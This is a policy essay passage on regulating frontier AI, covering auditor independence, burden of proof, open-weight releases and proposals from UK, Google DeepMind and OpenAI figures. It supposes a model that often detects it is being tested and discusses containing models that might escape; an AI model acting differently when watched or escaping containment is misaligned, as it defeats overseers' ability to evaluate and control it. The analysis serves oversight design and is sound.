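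Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. SB 813 says so, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework. A developer that pays for an audit gets little in return, because if someone later sues over harm its model caused, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Voluntary audits can still distinguish careful developers from careless ones if the careful ones volunteer and the careless ones would fail. Not having an audit would then start to count against a developer that could have bought one. The fee won't deter careless developers with billions in revenue, because they will hardly notice it. The audits' usefulness therefore depends on whether a weak developer would fail, which depends on who the auditors are and what they know how to check.

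Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend, by November 2026, whether California should require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit. If California does both, audits there could provide much stronger evidence than under SB 813.

### Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

Under SB 813, the company under assessment may pay the auditor at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the auditor may still hope for more work from the company. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million from each assessment and expects four more from the same client. If a critical report halves its chance of getting them, it loses $2 million in expected fees.

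Evaluators seem to feel this pressure already. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, says they tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* quotes her and also reports a proposal from Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists for companies and governments to pay into a common pool that would fund the evaluators. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for government, supports pooled funding. Pooled funding would mostly solve the problem of fees, but an evaluator who needs the company's goodwill to get access would still have a reason to avoid offending it.

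A developer that can choose its auditor can also look for a lenient one. Suppose that any one auditor would pass a safe developer 90 per cent of the time and a weak one 20 per cent of the time. A certificate then multiplies the odds that a developer is safe by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. But if a weak developer can quietly try five auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and publish the best result, its chance of getting a certificate is

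1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

A safe developer that does the same is almost certain to pass, so the certificate now multiplies the odds by only about 1.5.

Credit rating agencies are the standard warning. Before the crash of 2008, banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked its rating could go to a competitor. Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that government certification of the agencies did not prevent this. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, while a strict agency would have lost business at once. He adds that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

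Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around for an auditor. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make private auditors better at measuring safety. Anthropic's framework contains a possible reply. A government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning and randomly assign developers to the highly rated ones, so that evaluators would compete for ratings instead of clients.

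This is a good reply as long as the agency can recognise rigour. Rain forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, but an evaluator who wrongly clears a model of a one-in-a-million risk of disaster will probably never find out, and neither will the agency that rates them. The agency would have to judge the evaluator's reasoning without knowing the outcome, as ONR's inspectors do with reactor software.

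Scholl criticizes a scheme in which certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. SB 813 doesn't offer that protection, so a lenient audit under it does less damage, but developers also have less reason to seek an audit.

### Methods that nobody has agreed on

Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for each role on the development team, because no one else can audit that role's work. He also thinks auditors need access to staff more than to documents, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, worries that evaluators who work alongside those staff will come to think like them, and calls Amodei's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating evaluators between companies would help keep them willing to criticise, but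 they would lose some of the knowledge that made them useful.

Companies can also influence what evaluators publish. Amodei's plan would let Anthropic remove material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Edwards expects such decisions to be political and commercial. As a safeguard, a government agency could read the full report and check that the public version doesn't mislead.

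Supporters can fairly reply that audits never start with mature methods, and that SB 813 was written with this in mind. The bill has the state convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. But a legal duty to pass an audit can lower the quality of audits. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum.

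The second premise is therefore too strong. Evaluators who had enough access, were paid independently and did not fear losing the client could tell careful companies from careless ones, and could check claims about security and containment. They could not check claims about a model's alignment when its own developer can only guess whether it is aligned.

### Supervising a handful of developers one by one

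A regulator of frontier AI has less need for common rules than a regulator of 100,000 restaurants, because it can get to know each company it oversees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, at this scale, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by private firms. Britain's Labour Party similarly promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, in a manifesto quoted by LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

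The work looks manageable. If five developers each released six models a year, and ten people spent the Code of Practice's 20 working days on each, the total would be

5 × 6 × 10 × 20 = 6,000 working days

or about 27 full-time staff. That is fewer than the EU's AI Office already has in its evaluation unit, though it leaves out the time needed to watch models after release and to keep up with agents inside the companies.

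A supervisor that knew the companies well could set different conditions for each. It might let a developer with well-isolated computers run riskier experiments and require one with a poor record of handling alerts to have an evaluator on every shift. The third premise is therefore false as a general rule.

The assumption that supervisors cannot tell models apart is closer to the truth for alignment. A supervisor in that position can still treat developers differently, but only for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as better lawyers, friendlier executives or political connections. A developer treated more harshly on those grounds would have a good case in court. Bank supervisors approved operational risk models one bank at a time, which produced capital requirements that nobody could compare.

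As one protection against overreach, Anthropic's framework suggests that a regulator should hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and that no developer should gain or lose for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities or evaluation record. A developer with excellent test results could still pass where another fails, but two developers with equally inconclusive results on alignment would get the same decision.

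The common requirement would also apply only to models at the same capability level. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Capability is easier to measure than alignment, so a regulator could place heavier duties on the strongest model and lighter ones on the rest without knowing which was better aligned.

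### The same model before two regulators

A regulator that treats all developers alike could still be strict or lenient with them. Suppose a model has caused no serious harm in months of testing, but often detects that it is being tested. Suppose also that, after everyone has seen all the evidence, the best estimate is a 10 per cent chance that the model would cause a disaster.

The first regulator issues licences, and the developer must show that the chance of disaster is below 1 per cent before it may release the model. The second regulator does not issue licences, so it can stop a release only by persuading a court that the model is more likely than not to cause a disaster.

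| Chance of disaster, on the evidence | Regulator that issues licences | Regulator that must prove danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | Allows the release | Can't stop the release |
| 10 per cent | Refuses | Can't stop the release |
| 60 per cent | Refuses | Stops the release |

The two regulators have the same evidence and may be equally worried, but they reach opposite decisions whenever the chance lies between 1 and 50 per cent. Models stay in the middle of that range when claims about them cannot be tested. Better tests would move most models towards one end, beyond which the two regulators agree.

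Suppose five developers submit models with the same 10 per cent estimate. The licensing regulator refuses all five, and the other regulator lets all five through. Both regulators have pooled the developers, one under a strict rule and the other under a lax one. In the earlier example of 60 safe and 40 weak vendors, each vendor is more likely to be safe than weak. A regulator that had to prove each vendor weak therefore could not impose the barrier on any of them, even though imposing it on all of them would be worthwhile.

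The burden of proof also affects what developers choose to find out. A developer facing the first regulator would pay for research that might bring the estimate below 1 per cent. Under the second regulator, it can release the model anyway, and new evidence can only count against it. American chemical producers were in this position under the 1976 law.

Most regulators of frontier AI are closer to the second kind. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn, but a developer doesn't need its permission to release one. British regulators can't test models before release or block releases that pose unacceptable risks, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The UK AI Security Institute tests models only because developers let it.

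Compulsory testing alone doesn't change this. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed American framework under which a federal body would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block it. If the body missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an overworked agency would be lenient. The American counterpart of Britain's institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

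Anthropic's framework lists several ways to give a regulator power over unsafe models. Under one combination of them, the regulator could act only on specific violations, not on its own view of the risk. One violation is that the independent evaluator had too little time or access. Another is that the evaluation, or the developer's own assessment, found a significant risk of catastrophe. An evaluation as short as Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra might well fall under the first. But if an evaluator had six months and full access, and concluded that nobody could tell whether the model was safe, that would not clearly be a violation of either kind. The regulator's power to act on uncertainty may therefore depend on whether more access would reduce it.

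### Why a power to refuse doesn't guarantee caution

In June 2026 Dario Amodei argued that governments should model AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. He wants mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Aviation regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft, but Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 while conceding that it couldn't fully verify the software.

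Refusing approval also does harm, and a regulator that refuses everything soon has to justify that harm. Refusal would have denied airlines the A320, and it could deny patients drugs that a powerful model might help to discover. If no developer can ever show that the chance of disaster is below 1 per cent, a licensing regulator has to either ban such models permanently or base approval on something else. Aviation regulators faced a similar choice and now ask vendors whether they met DO-178C's objectives. An AI regulator would probably ask whether the developer ran the agreed tests, contained its agents and kept good records.

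That could still be a strict common requirement, in that it would demand a great deal of work from every developer. But unlike ONR's claim limit, it could not force an operator to provide a backup. AI regulators could imitate ONR's limit by giving developers little credit for alignment and requiring containment or limits on what a model may do. Such restrictions would take little value away from a model that answers questions on an isolated computer, but much more from an agent that customers pay for because it can act on the open internet. The requirement would therefore be most burdensome for the systems where doubt about alignment matters most.

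### Weights that nobody can recall

The case for putting the burden on developers is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose two developers have equally capable models with the same safeguards, and each model has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would cause 10 units of harm a month. One developer keeps the model on its own computers. If the flaw appears, the developer notices and withdraws the model after a month, so the expected harm is

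0.05 × 10 × 1 = 0.5

The other developer publishes its weights. Thousands of people download them, and attackers find them useful for three years, whatever the developer does after the first month. The expected harm is

0.05 × 10 × 36 = 18

A regulator that must prove danger before acting can reasonably wait for evidence about a hosted model, because it can learn from the first month's harm and stop the rest. For a published model, waiting amounts to having no policy, because by the time the regulator has proof, it can no longer stop the harm.

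Supporters of open models can reply that published weights let outside researchers find flaws the developer missed, and help people who defend computers as well as those who attack them. Publishing weights also adds risk only if the model enables harm that existing public models don't, which is why the Code of Practice exempts models weaker than public ones from its security requirements. These arguments are strong for a model a year behind the best public ones, but much weaker for the first model that can break into well-protected systems by itself.

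A regulator can treat these two developers differently without testing any safeguard, since it can see which one is publishing its weights. It could therefore require advance approval only for irreversible releases of frontier models. But a thief can publish a hosted model's weights, so a regulator worried about irreversible releases would also want strict security from the developer that keeps its weights private.

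### The British committee's "Guardrails for Growth"

In November 2026 the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a law that would move much of the burden of proof to developers. The committee had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from the UK AI Security Institute, with powers to pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit releases, and suspend services with uncontrollable risks. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims, and a material change in a model's abilities or safeguards would trigger a new assessment. The report also lists the irreversible release of some models as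 one of ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards.

Of the recent proposals, this is the closest to the licensing regulator in the thought experiment. Its effect on untestable claims depends on how "substantiate" is interpreted. If developers had to show that a model will almost never do serious harm, none could release a high-risk system, but nearly all could if a good process and clean test results were enough. The committee would let ministers decide how much risk is acceptable, with the institute providing evidence and the regulator enforcing the decision. Ministers seem the right people to decide this, because the question is how much danger the public should accept in return for the benefits. But ministers who also want AI companies to invest in Britain may set a lenient limit.

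The government doesn't have to accept any of this. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that the government has introduced no AI bill and has rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for models in an emergency. But political interest is growing. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI bill too, and that its proposals might require high-risk systems to get approval before release. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts should assess how well companies manage their risks. Asking companies to accept an assessment is a much smaller step than letting a regulator refuse them approval. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) adds that he has offered the institute's help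 with the assessments.

### Demis Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulating body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers whose models scored highly enough on a set of benchmarks would share new models with the body 30 days before release. The body would test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and check how well the models' guardrails withstood attempts to bypass them. Participation would be voluntary at first. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* quotes him as saying that the assessment must be "shown to be effective and robust" before a pass becomes compulsory in the American market.

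That condition reverses the railway approach. CENELEC advises against using machine learning until accepted methods exist, whereas Hassabis would let developers release their models in the meantime. His body could make a filter test compulsory fairly soon, since the UK AI Security Institute already has one. It might never require an alignment test, because nobody may ever show that one is effective. Meanwhile, developers would face no requirement on alignment, the safeguard that is hardest to check. A body with many of the developers' own experts on its committees would also have little reason to hurry.

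The plan's advantage is that companies might accept it. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September. Once a testing body exists, it could later gain the power to refuse, and by then it would have years of results to base its decisions on.

### OpenAI's call for safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to make safety cases before continuing training runs. Developers would bear the burden of proof earlier than under the other two proposals, while the model is still inside the company. A developer that couldn't make the case would have to stop training, so doubt would count against the developer.

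The claim that training can safely continue would also be easier to support than a claim that the model is safe to release. The developer would need to show that the unfinished model can't escape or do serious damage where it is, not that it will behave well with millions of users. Much of that depends on containment, which an inspector can largely check. An early safety case could also argue that the model is still too weak to be dangerous. That argument becomes less useful as models improve, and containment becomes harder to demonstrate when a model is good at finding software flaws.

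Developers already stop work on similar grounds. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks. But each company decided for itself when to stop and what would be enough to resume. If developers also judge their own safety cases, the proposal would change only what they have to document.

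An outside reviewer would make the requirement enforceable but would also expose its drawbacks. When OpenAI paused work that didn't meet its new security rules, the pause included some safety and alignment research, which the company then prioritized. A reviewer that stopped every run with an inconclusive case could delay the experiments most likely to produce better evidence, so it would need a way to let those continue under tighter containment.
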